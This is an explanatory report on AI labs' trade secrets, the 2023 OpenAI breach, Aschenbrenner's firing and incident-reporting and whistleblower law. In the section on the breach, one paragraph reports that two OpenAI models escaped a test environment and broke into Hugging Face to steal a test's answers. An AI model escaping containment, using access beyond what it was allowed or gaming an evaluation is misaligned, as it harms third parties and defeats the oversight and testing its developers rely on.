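# Disputes at AI labs over leaks, security concerns and the 2024 right-to-warn letter

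## Secrets, leaks and warnings at AI companies

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They keep much of what they know about their models confidential, partly to stay ahead of competitors and partly because a stolen model could end up with a hostile government. Bullock and Arnold (2025) observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped build a model will often be the only ones able to identify its risks. An employee who discloses that knowledge may be both warning the public and breaking a contract. Disputes over such disclosures have led to dismissals at several companies, an open letter from 13 current and former employees in June 2024, and new legislation.

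### What the companies keep secret

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, explains that a thief gets a working system that can be used immediately and trained further, without paying for the research. A 2024 RAND study dealt only with weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 study, puts the number of distinct ways to steal weights at 38 in its *Securing AI Model Weights*.

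Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and designs that would help a rival build a similar model. They include new architectures, better ways of cleaning training data, and techniques for improving a model after its main training run. Stealing one doesn't give the thief a working model, so the benefit comes later, but it lasts longer because the same method can improve every model the thief goes on to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. Anyone who had obtained that technique before its inventors published it could have made all their later models more usable. To profit from a stolen method, the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them. Better methods are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to bring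 a language model to a fixed level of performance, which halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

An AI company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are scattered through code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable methods can be explained in a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said that an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could give away a major idea. Protecting methods therefore means controlling what employees say and to whom. The main remedy in the RAND framework is compartmentalisation, which lets each employee see only part of the work. The framework's strictest levels also limit researchers' travel and communication. Compartmentalisation is meant to reduce the number of people who know all of a valuable method, but it probably also reduces the number who can tell when a project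 has become dangerous.

Developers also guard product plans, internal test results, and weaknesses in their own security. Product plans are ordinary business secrets, but test results and security weaknesses are harder to classify because outsiders may have a strong interest in them. A test may show that a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, and a security flaw may let a foreign intelligence service copy the weights. Publishing the details too early could help an attacker, but if the company never tells anyone, the government and the public cannot judge whether it is handling the danger well.

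### Why companies fear theft

The clearest court case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages describing the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that an 11-day trial ended in January 2026 with guilty verdicts on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. According to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026),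 Ding was sentenced to a year in prison less one day and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is good evidence that an insider can take a lot of valuable material, but weaker evidence of state spying.

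Public information about state spying on AI companies comes mostly from press reports and the companies' own statements. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation that mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put up "tented spaces" inside its offices. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for roles that involve monitoring its own staff, and it told investors in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that people using false identities apply to it for jobs. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, whereas the newspaper relied in part on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans.

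Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without an insider's help through distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Stricter rules on what employees may say would do little to stop distillation.

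*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. That may be enough against criminals, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper it was well below what they would need against a state like China. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its measures could not withstand sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers. Both sides in a dispute can cite these facts, since a company with weak defences has reason to be strict with its staff, and an employee who thinks the defences are weak has something important to report.

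### How contracts keep employees quiet

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to disclose the employer's non-public information. Most technology workers sign one when they are hired, and few would turn down a job over it. The wording is often broad enough to cover safety problems as well as training methods. Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that these agreements can deter disclosure even where a court might not enforce them. Judges sometimes refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce confidentiality terms against a genuine whistleblower. But an employee cannot know in advance whether a judge would do so, and the prospect of a lawsuit from a large company is enough to keep many people silent.

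A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. Someone bound only by a confidentiality agreement can still say that a publicly available product is unsafe, but a former employee who has also signed a non-disparagement clause risks a claim for breach of contract by saying so.

Vested equity consists of company shares or profit rights that an employee has already earned. If the company can cancel it, it can put pressure on employees, who stand to lose pay for work they have already done. OpenAI's exit papers, which became public in May 2024, required departing staff to accept broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold point out that this promise did not change the law, and another developer could still have offered its staff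 a similar contract.

### Leaks and whistleblowing

To leak is to pass an employer's confidential information to someone not authorised to have it. The employer usually decides what is confidential and who may see it. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. An act can easily be both, because whether it is a leak depends on the company's rules, while whether it is whistleblowing depends on what the information is and who receives it.

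Suppose an engineer discovers that an old test account can download the weights of an unreleased model. She tells her manager, who does nothing for a month. She then sends the internal report on the flaw to an official at a government cybersecurity agency. This is a leak, because nobody at the company authorised it, and it is also whistleblowing, because the official may be able to get the flaw fixed. Selling the report to a competitor would have been only a leak, and taking it to the company's board, which is entitled to see it, would have been only whistleblowing.

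If the company fires this engineer for leaking, its stated reason is true, but it may still be a pretext that hides the real one. Perhaps other employees send documents outside the company every week and keep their jobs, and she was fired because her report embarrassed an executive. Even with proof that she broke the rule, an outsider would also need to know how the company treated others who broke it, and companies seldom publish that.

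### Who can receive a concern

An employee with a concern can take it to several kinds of recipient. In order of distance from the company, they are:

1. A manager. The information stays inside and the company can respond quickly, but the manager may be responsible for the problem.
2. The board of directors, which can overrule the chief executive or dismiss him. Board members depend heavily on management for what they know, so a direct report from staff may be news to them.
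3. A regulator or other government official, who may have legal powers that nobody inside the company has. This is usually the first step at which confidential information leaves the building.
4. An outside expert. Some developers let an independent evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, examine their models or incidents. An evaluator can judge a technical claim better than most officials can, though it cannot order the company to do anything. The company may have approved some conversations with it and not others.
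5. The press and the public. Publicity can put pressure on a company that has ignored everyone else. It also reaches competitors and foreign governments, and nobody can take the information back.

A protected recipient is a person or body that a law or policy lets an employee report to without punishment. California's main whistleblower statute covers reports made inside the company or to a government agency. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover the same kinds of reports. Bullock and Arnold note that it would probably not protect anyone who went to the media or a watchdog group. An employee whose managers and board have dismissed a concern may therefore find that the law does not protect her if she tells the only people still willing to listen.

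### The gap in US whistleblower law

No general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the Grassley bill, stresses that Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of misconduct. Railway workers have one such law and food companies' employees have another. State statutes fill some of the gaps, as do court rulings that forbid employers to fire people for reasons that violate clear public policy. Those rulings vary by state, and even a lawyer may struggle to predict how a court will apply them.

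Most frontier AI developers have their headquarters in California, so the most important law for their staff is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It forbids retaliation against an employee who reports a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation. The Institute for Law & AI calls the statute quite strong, but an employee must have a violation to report, and few laws govern how companies build or release AI models. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the June 2024 open letter, makes the same criticism of whistleblower protections in general.

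Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose routine safety test finds that users could coax its new model into planning cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Because competitors are releasing new models, the company releases this one too, with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and it describes the test results inaccurately in public. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but until then it is very uncertain whether the company has broken any law. If an employee confidentially gave the test results to a government agency and the company fired her for it, she might have no legal claim.

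Trade-secret law makes the employee's position worse. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An unpublished test result could well qualify. Wrongfully disclosing a trade secret can lead to a lawsuit or even criminal charges. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports something that isn't illegal can therefore lack both protection against dismissal and immunity for handing over the document.

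Lawmakers have reason to be careful about closing this gap. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a competitor's methods by hiring one of its engineers. A public account of how a model helps to make a weapon could also teach someone to make it. These are good reasons to limit who may receive a report and how much detail it may contain, but much weaker reasons to protect only reports of illegal conduct. Other whistleblower laws don't require illegality. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety. Federal employees have a similar protection, and railway workers may report hazardous conditions. California now protects some reports of "catastrophic risks" from AI, as OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes,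 but that law did not exist during most of the disputes of 2023 and 2024.

### OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI is at the centre of more of these disputes than any other company, and its internal politics in 2023 explain some of the distrust behind them. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. In July the company set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of its existing computing power and aimed to solve the problem in four years. In November Sutskever and other directors removed Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, writes that Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's investor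 Microsoft, quickly negotiated Altman's return amid fears that the company would split, and that Sutskever apologised within days for his part in the removal. Employees had watched the board use its strongest power over management and lose in less than a week. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024.

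## The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its AI technology. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the police. The public learned of the breach when the New York Times reported it on 4 July 2024. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted that report as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

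### What happened

The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, but never reached the systems on which the company stores and develops its models. The hacker therefore stole algorithmic secrets, not model weights, and could not use them to run GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model that spring. The hacker may have learned something about how the company made it, but outsiders cannot tell how much. The forum probably held failed ideas and unfinished arguments as well as working methods, and a single useful thread could be worth more than all the others.

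OpenAI's executives announced the breach at an all-hands meeting in the company's San Francisco offices in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought the theft did not endanger the country, since they took the hacker for a private person who, as far as they knew, had no connection to a foreign state. OpenAI did not contact the FBI or other law enforcement. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) attributes that decision to the same belief about the hacker. This is a natural reading, though the Times report mentions the two facts together without saying that one caused the other.

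Some employees feared that China or another foreign adversary could steal OpenAI's technology, which was then mostly a tool for work and research but which they thought could eventually endanger US national security. The executives' belief that the hacker worked alone is little reassurance, because if one person could read the forum, an intelligence service presumably could too. Staff also began to question how seriously the company took security. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports that the breach led an employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, to send the board a memo, a connection that the next section examines.

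### How much of this is certain

Most of the account comes from two people who knew about the incident and spoke anonymously to the Times. OpenAI later confirmed parts of it. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the newspaper that the company had "addressed" the incident and shared it with the board before Aschenbrenner joined. The company told Jackson that it had informed the board and employees in 2023 and had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

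OpenAI's comments do not confirm what the hacker took, what the executives believed about the hacker, or why nobody called the FBI. However, the company had a strong incentive to correct any mistake, especially one made by a newspaper that was suing it for copyright infringement. Bourgeois disputed Aschenbrenner's description of the incident and of OpenAI's security in general, but the Times printed no denial of its two sources' account.

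Some reprints are shorter. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) leaves out Bourgeois's remark about the incident and the clause about the board, so a reader would think the executives had told only the staff. The omission matters because the board could have overruled the executives.

The Times did not explain how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted, or how the executives concluded that the hacker had no state backing. Their evidence for that conclusion would be the most useful to know, because much of the case for their decision depends on it.

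### The case for saying nothing

A company that loses its customers' data needs to warn them so that they can change their passwords or watch their bank accounts, but customers could have done nothing useful about a stolen discussion of model design. Other hackers would also have learned from a public announcement that OpenAI's researchers discussed their methods on a system that someone had already broken into, and rivals might have started looking for the stolen material.

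There was also little sign in 2023 that the theft could hurt the public soon. Even in its 2024 report, the Times found "not much evidence" that AI at the time was a significant national security risk. It cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others in which AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper that the company's latest technology would probably not do huge harm to society if someone else had it. She thought it might speed up a bad actor's work later, but called that "really speculative".

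OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting and also informed the board. Executives who wanted a cover-up would have told far fewer people, since anyone at the meeting could have called a reporter. The news still stayed inside the company for more than a year, probably in part because employees had signed confidentiality agreements.

### The case against

None of these arguments explains why OpenAI did not call the FBI. A confidential report would not have alerted rivals or other hackers. The executives thought the hacker had no ties to a foreign government, but the FBI could have checked this much better than OpenAI. A private hacker can work for a government under contract, or steal first and look for a buyer afterwards. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Jackson that "state-backed cybercrime groups and mercenaries" were aggressively targeting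 AI companies, but he was speaking about the industry in general, not this hacker.

OpenAI has since publicly disclosed an attempted attack, though a failed attack is easier to publicise than a successful one. In October 2024 it said that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of operating from China, had targeted its staff earlier that year. Fortune (2024) reported that the group posed as a ChatGPT user and sent employees emails with malware that could have taken screenshots and copied data, but OpenAI's security controls stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes.

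In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a successful attack. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), two of OpenAI's own models escaped from a locked-down test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent because the victim was another company. It is still unclear whether OpenAI would now announce a theft of its own secrets, like the one in 2023.

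Silence about the breach also affected what lawmakers knew. In August 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to publish a safety and security protocol. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor on 21 August to oppose it, stressing its support for federal regulation instead. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), responded the next day with *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, an open letter to Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature's leaders. They accused OpenAI of claiming "strict internal security controls" when it had suffered "a major security breach" and several other security problems. They argued that the public needed accurate information and could not rely on what companies chose to disclose.

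The letter links to the Times report on the breach but adds no new facts about it, and it does not describe the other security concerns. Its phrase about strict controls links to the written testimony that Sam Altman gave the Senate on 16 May 2023, only weeks after the all-hands meeting. If Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted him correctly, Altman assured senators that OpenAI had strict internal controls when his staff knew about the breach and the public did not. His statement may still have been true, because the hacker never reached the systems that held the models, but a senator who knew about the breach could have asked him about it.

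Saunders went further a month later, when he testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He had resigned from OpenAI that February after three years researching ways to understand and control AI systems. Saunders (2024), *Written Testimony*, states that for "long periods of time" vulnerabilities would have allowed him "or hundreds of other engineers" to get around access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Transcript*, has "employees" instead of "engineers", which could include many more people.

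This is a different weakness from the one the hacker used. Saunders was talking about insiders taking whole AI systems, not discussions. He did not claim that anyone had stolen a system, and he gave no dates or technical details that an outsider could check. His testimony still bears on the breach because he worked at OpenAI throughout 2023, so the vulnerabilities may have existed when the hacker got in. If so, an outsider who took over the right employee's account could perhaps have used them. The hacker's failure to reach the models is reassuring only if it was due to more than luck, and OpenAI has said nothing publicly that settles whether it was.

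OpenAI's decision not to announce the breach publicly in April 2023 looks defensible, at least until the company had fixed the problem. Keeping the breach from the government is much harder to defend. A later section discusses whether an employee could have made it public under the principles of the right-to-warn letter.

### Would OpenAI have to report it today?

Legislators and regulators have written several incident-reporting rules since 2023. To see whether those rules would have changed anything, suppose the same breach happened to a large frontier developer now. An outsider reads the employee forum and copies discussions of model design, but takes no weights or customer data. Nobody is hurt, and no AI model plays a part in the attack.

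Four sets of rules could apply. *California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is voluntary, but developers of general-purpose AI models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule adopted in 2023 covers cyberattacks against listed companies. The table compares the forum breach with a theft of model weights that injures nobody.

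| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Design discussions stolen | Weights stolen, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | State Office of Emergency Services | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | An office in the state Department of Financial Services | Not reportable | Not reportable |
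| EU code of practice | 5 days after the developer learns that its model was involved | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |
| SEC rule | 4 business days after the company decides the incident is material | The public | Reportable if material | Reportable if material |

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways:

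- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

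The forum breach meets none of these definitions. The hacker was a person, not a model, and took no weights and caused no physical harm. Even the theft of the weights of OpenAI's best model would not be reportable until someone was hurt, and by then the thief could have had the model for months. The 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury also applies only to critical safety incidents.

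The legislature deliberately narrowed the bill, with one amendment limiting certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a state office that had to read about every suspicious login would soon stop reading carefully. But a stolen model is more serious, and a report of the theft is most useful before anyone has misused the model.

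New York's history is similar. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version the legislature first passed, which defined a reportable "safety incident" to include theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt, and "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls". A lawyer could have argued that a break-in to the messaging system was such a failure. However, the developer would have had to report it only if it was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which is difficult to show for forum posts.

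When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments aligned the law with California's, and the final definition of a critical safety incident is substantively the same. New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline, but it doesn't apply to a breach that falls outside the definition.

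The EU code is harder to apply. It asks developers to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", including the exfiltration of model weights. Under the code's glossary, "including" introduces examples rather than a complete list, so other kinds of breach can count. Exfiltration covers an unauthorised person taking the weights "or associated assets of a model" from secure storage. The glossary does not define associated assets, which might include design documents, but an employee forum would be hard to describe as secure storage.

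The larger obstacle is that a developer has to report a breach only if its model's involvement led to the breach, directly or indirectly. *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, likewise refers to a serious incident caused by the development or use of a model. Breaking into OpenAI's forum did not require a model. A developer could argue on the same grounds that it need not report an ordinary theft of weights, although the code lists such theft as an example. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so it has had little time to clarify them.

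The SEC rule comes closest to covering the breach, though its purpose is to protect investors. It applies to any unauthorised event on a company's information systems that puts the confidentiality of information there at risk, which clearly includes the forum breach. The company must then decide whether the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A breach that exposes no customer data can still be material if it damages the company's competitive position. An AI company's value depends heavily on methods that its rivals lack, so the theft of a major one could well be material, while the theft of a few vague discussions might not be.

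This duty would not have applied to OpenAI in 2023, because the rule covers companies that file regular reports with the SEC and took effect only that December. A listed developer can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the US attorney general can delay publication if it would endanger national security or public safety. The rule therefore addresses the main worries about publicity, but the company's executives are the first to judge whether a breach is material.

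OpenAI would probably have to report the 2023 breach today only if it were a listed company and considered the theft material. A report under the California or New York law would not become public, because both laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. They do provide for annual summaries without company names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

California's law might still discourage the kind of assurance that Saunders and Kokotajlo complained about. It forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights, but it need not cover algorithmic secrets, so a developer could lose many of those without breaking any promise in its framework.

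### Tighter security since the breach

Before the Times published its report, OpenAI had created a Safety and Security Committee. Its members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and who also joined OpenAI's board. Matt Knight, the company's head of security, told the newspaper that OpenAI had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. Federal and California law forbid the company to reject workers because of their nationality, so it could not exclude people from countries it distrusted, though it could still limit what each employee saw. Knight said that OpenAI needed "the best and brightest minds", and that this brought some risks.

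OpenAI tightened its security in 2025. The Financial Times reported that July that the company kept some proprietary technology on computers without an internet connection, used fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms, and blocked outgoing internet connections unless someone had specifically approved them. During work on the model that became o1, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI had sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The tented spaces and CIA recruits that Constantin describes are further security measures.

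These measures address the weaknesses exposed in 2023 fairly directly. If researchers discussed their most valuable methods elsewhere, a hacker who got into the messaging system would find less, and stricter access controls should leave fewer engineers able to copy a model. The measures may not be enough against a determined state, given the low security ratings Mehta reported in 2026.

Such compartmentalisation can make it harder for employees to discover and report security flaws. Saunders did not work in security, yet he knew enough about OpenAI's access controls to tell the Senate that hundreds of engineers could have bypassed them. A researcher in his position today might know only about his own project. He would have less to report if the controls now work, but he would also be less likely to learn of a serious flaw that remained in another team's systems, and the people who did know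 might be the ones responsible for it.

Sharing information only with those who need it can also limit who is able to object to how a company handles a breach. In April 2023, OpenAI executives told the whole staff about the breach, and some employees disagreed with their view of the danger. Under a need-to-know policy, the executives could reasonably have told only a dozen security specialists. OpenAI could offset this by giving its Safety and Security Committee, or an independent evaluator, access to every project and to a full record of security incidents. Staff would still need a safe way to tell the committee or evaluator about flaws missing from that record.

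## The 2024 firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the firings, citing one unnamed person who said that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He also said that OpenAI had previously warned him for sending its board a memo about weak security, and that it would otherwise have warned him over the document instead of firing him. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his departure.

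The Information could not establish what the two men had leaked. It described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman five months earlier. It also noted that few other staff changes had become public since Altman regained his board seat in March. The story's only evidence that Altman's side was retaliating was timing and association, though readers could easily draw that conclusion. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* adds, citing The Information, that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

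Very little is public about Izmailov. He worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team, and he and Aschenbrenner wrote a December 2023 paper with ten others on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Gizmodo, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking to journalists. It gives the same reason for Izmailov's dismissal without naming a source. Aschenbrenner says he shared information with researchers, which contradicts the claim in his case, though it could be true of Izmailov. Izmailov does not appear to have given his side in public, and OpenAI has not explained what he disclosed or to whom. His dismissal is therefore poor evidence about how OpenAI treats its critics, but any explanation of Aschenbrenner's firing has to be consistent with Izmailov's dismissal at the same time.

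### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner told his story in Dwarkesh Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview of more than four hours released on 4 June 2024, the date of the right-to-warn letter. Patel introduced him as a friend. That day Aschenbrenner also published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the future of AI, and he was launching an investment firm based on the same ideas. One of the essay's themes was that AI companies needed far better protection against Chinese spies. His story of losing his job for saying so helped promote the essay, which is a reason for some caution about his account.

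Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 as one of the first members of the Superalignment team. That year, he told Patel, he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. He complained that leaders told him security was their top priority but never put it first when basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs. William Saunders's later Senate testimony about OpenAI's access controls makes the memo's criticism easier to believe.

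A few weeks after he wrote the memo, there was "a major security incident", which he did not describe. It worried him enough to send the memo to a couple of board members. Within days, he said, OpenAI's leaders made it very clear that they were unhappy about this. He had the impression that the board had "hassled" them about security, though his "apparently" suggests he heard this second-hand.

The human resources department then gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board. Aschenbrenner said the HR representative told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He admitted that he probably had not been at his most diplomatic.

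If OpenAI did warn Aschenbrenner for taking his security memo to the board, that is the most serious part of his story. The board's job was to oversee management, and it could not do that well if employees needed management's permission to tell it about security problems. Patel suggested in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, but he also found it odd for HR to treat the board as an adversary. One more innocent explanation could be that HR had good reason to object to something the memo may have said about Chinese colleagues, and that Aschenbrenner may have remembered the warning as being about the board. Nobody has published the memo or the warning.

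He gave OpenAI's leaders other reasons to be annoyed with him. When the board removed Altman in November 2023, Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who did not sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return, despite pressure to sign. By then he agreed that the directors should probably resign because they had lost the employees' trust, but he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them. He also pressed the company to keep its public commitments and asked whether it should build essential AI infrastructure with authoritarian governments.

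OpenAI nevertheless promoted Aschenbrenner a few months before firing him. Sutskever supported the promotion and, as Aschenbrenner recalls, wrote that the company was lucky to have him.

In April 2024 a lawyer took him aside for a conversation that quickly became hostile. The lawyer asked about:

- his views on AI progress and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything the human brain can
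- how much security AGI would need, and whether the government should be involved in it
- whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company
- what he had been doing while the board was removing Altman

OpenAI then spoke to a couple of Aschenbrenner's colleagues and told him he was fired. It had found the alleged leak by going through all his digital files from his time at the company. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly that the security memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning".

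When Patel asked whether that meant sharing the memo with the board, Aschenbrenner said it meant the warning he had received for the memo. By this account, OpenAI punished him for the leak, and more severely because of his disciplinary record. Transformer's headline, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, simplifies this, although the article also quotes his more careful statement that the memo was "a major reason".

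### The document he shared

OpenAI told its employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. He and others pressed the company to say what he had leaked. He told Patel that the company's full answer was that he had shared a brainstorming document with three external researchers for feedback. He had written the document in 2023 about the preparedness, safety and security measures that would be needed on the way to AGI.

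Aschenbrenner wrote the document in a day, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, so probably around September. He shared it as a Google Doc from his OpenAI email address, which someone trying to hide a leak would be unlikely to do. He said he had first checked it for sensitive information and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document also linked to some internal slides, but people outside the company could not open them through the link.

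When Aschenbrenner asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a single line about plans for AGI by 2027–2028 and the lack of a timetable for preparedness. He thought this was absurd, because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team four years to solve its problem and, he said, Altman talked about such timelines in public all the time.

The dates support this answer. Four years from July 2023 is July 2027, so anyone could have guessed that OpenAI thought very powerful AI might arrive around then. But a public deadline for safety research differs slightly from an internal plan that assumes AGI by a certain year, since a company might want the research finished well before AGI arrives.

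Aschenbrenner's answer does not address the other half of the line, about preparedness, and Transformer omits that half. His summary of the line is too brief to be sure what it said. If it said that OpenAI was planning for AGI by 2027–2028 but had set no dates for being ready, it revealed a gap in the company's planning that the public did not know about. That information would have interested a regulator, or anyone worried about safety, more than a competitor, who could hardly have used it to build a better model.

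Sharing the line may have broken the rules even though it had no commercial value, because a confidentiality agreement can cover trivial information. It matters more whether OpenAI allowed this kind of sharing. Aschenbrenner said it was "totally normal" at the time for staff to send safety ideas to outside researchers and ask for comments. If managers knew about the practice and accepted it, he had some reason to think he was authorised. However, he did not claim that anyone had approved this document. He decided for himself what was too sensitive to send, and the reference to the cluster shows that the internal version contained something worth protecting. A company could reasonably want a second person to make that check, but it should tell staff about that requirement before firing someone for not following it.

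Aschenbrenner said he had talked to a few dozen former colleagues about the firing and all of them thought it was insane. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, treats this as confirmation that Aschenbrenner's conduct was normal at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence than that, because the colleagues are unnamed and were reacting to Aschenbrenner's account. A statement from one colleague who had sent out similar documents without objection would be stronger evidence.

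### The other charges and the equity

OpenAI gave Aschenbrenner further reasons, including that he had been unforthcoming during the investigation. He said he had remembered discussing these ideas with external researchers, but not at first which of them had received the document, which was more than six months old. His explanation is easy to believe, since he had spent only a day on the document. Someone with something to hide might say the same, but he would have gained little by concealing the names, since OpenAI had the file and a Google Doc normally shows who has access.

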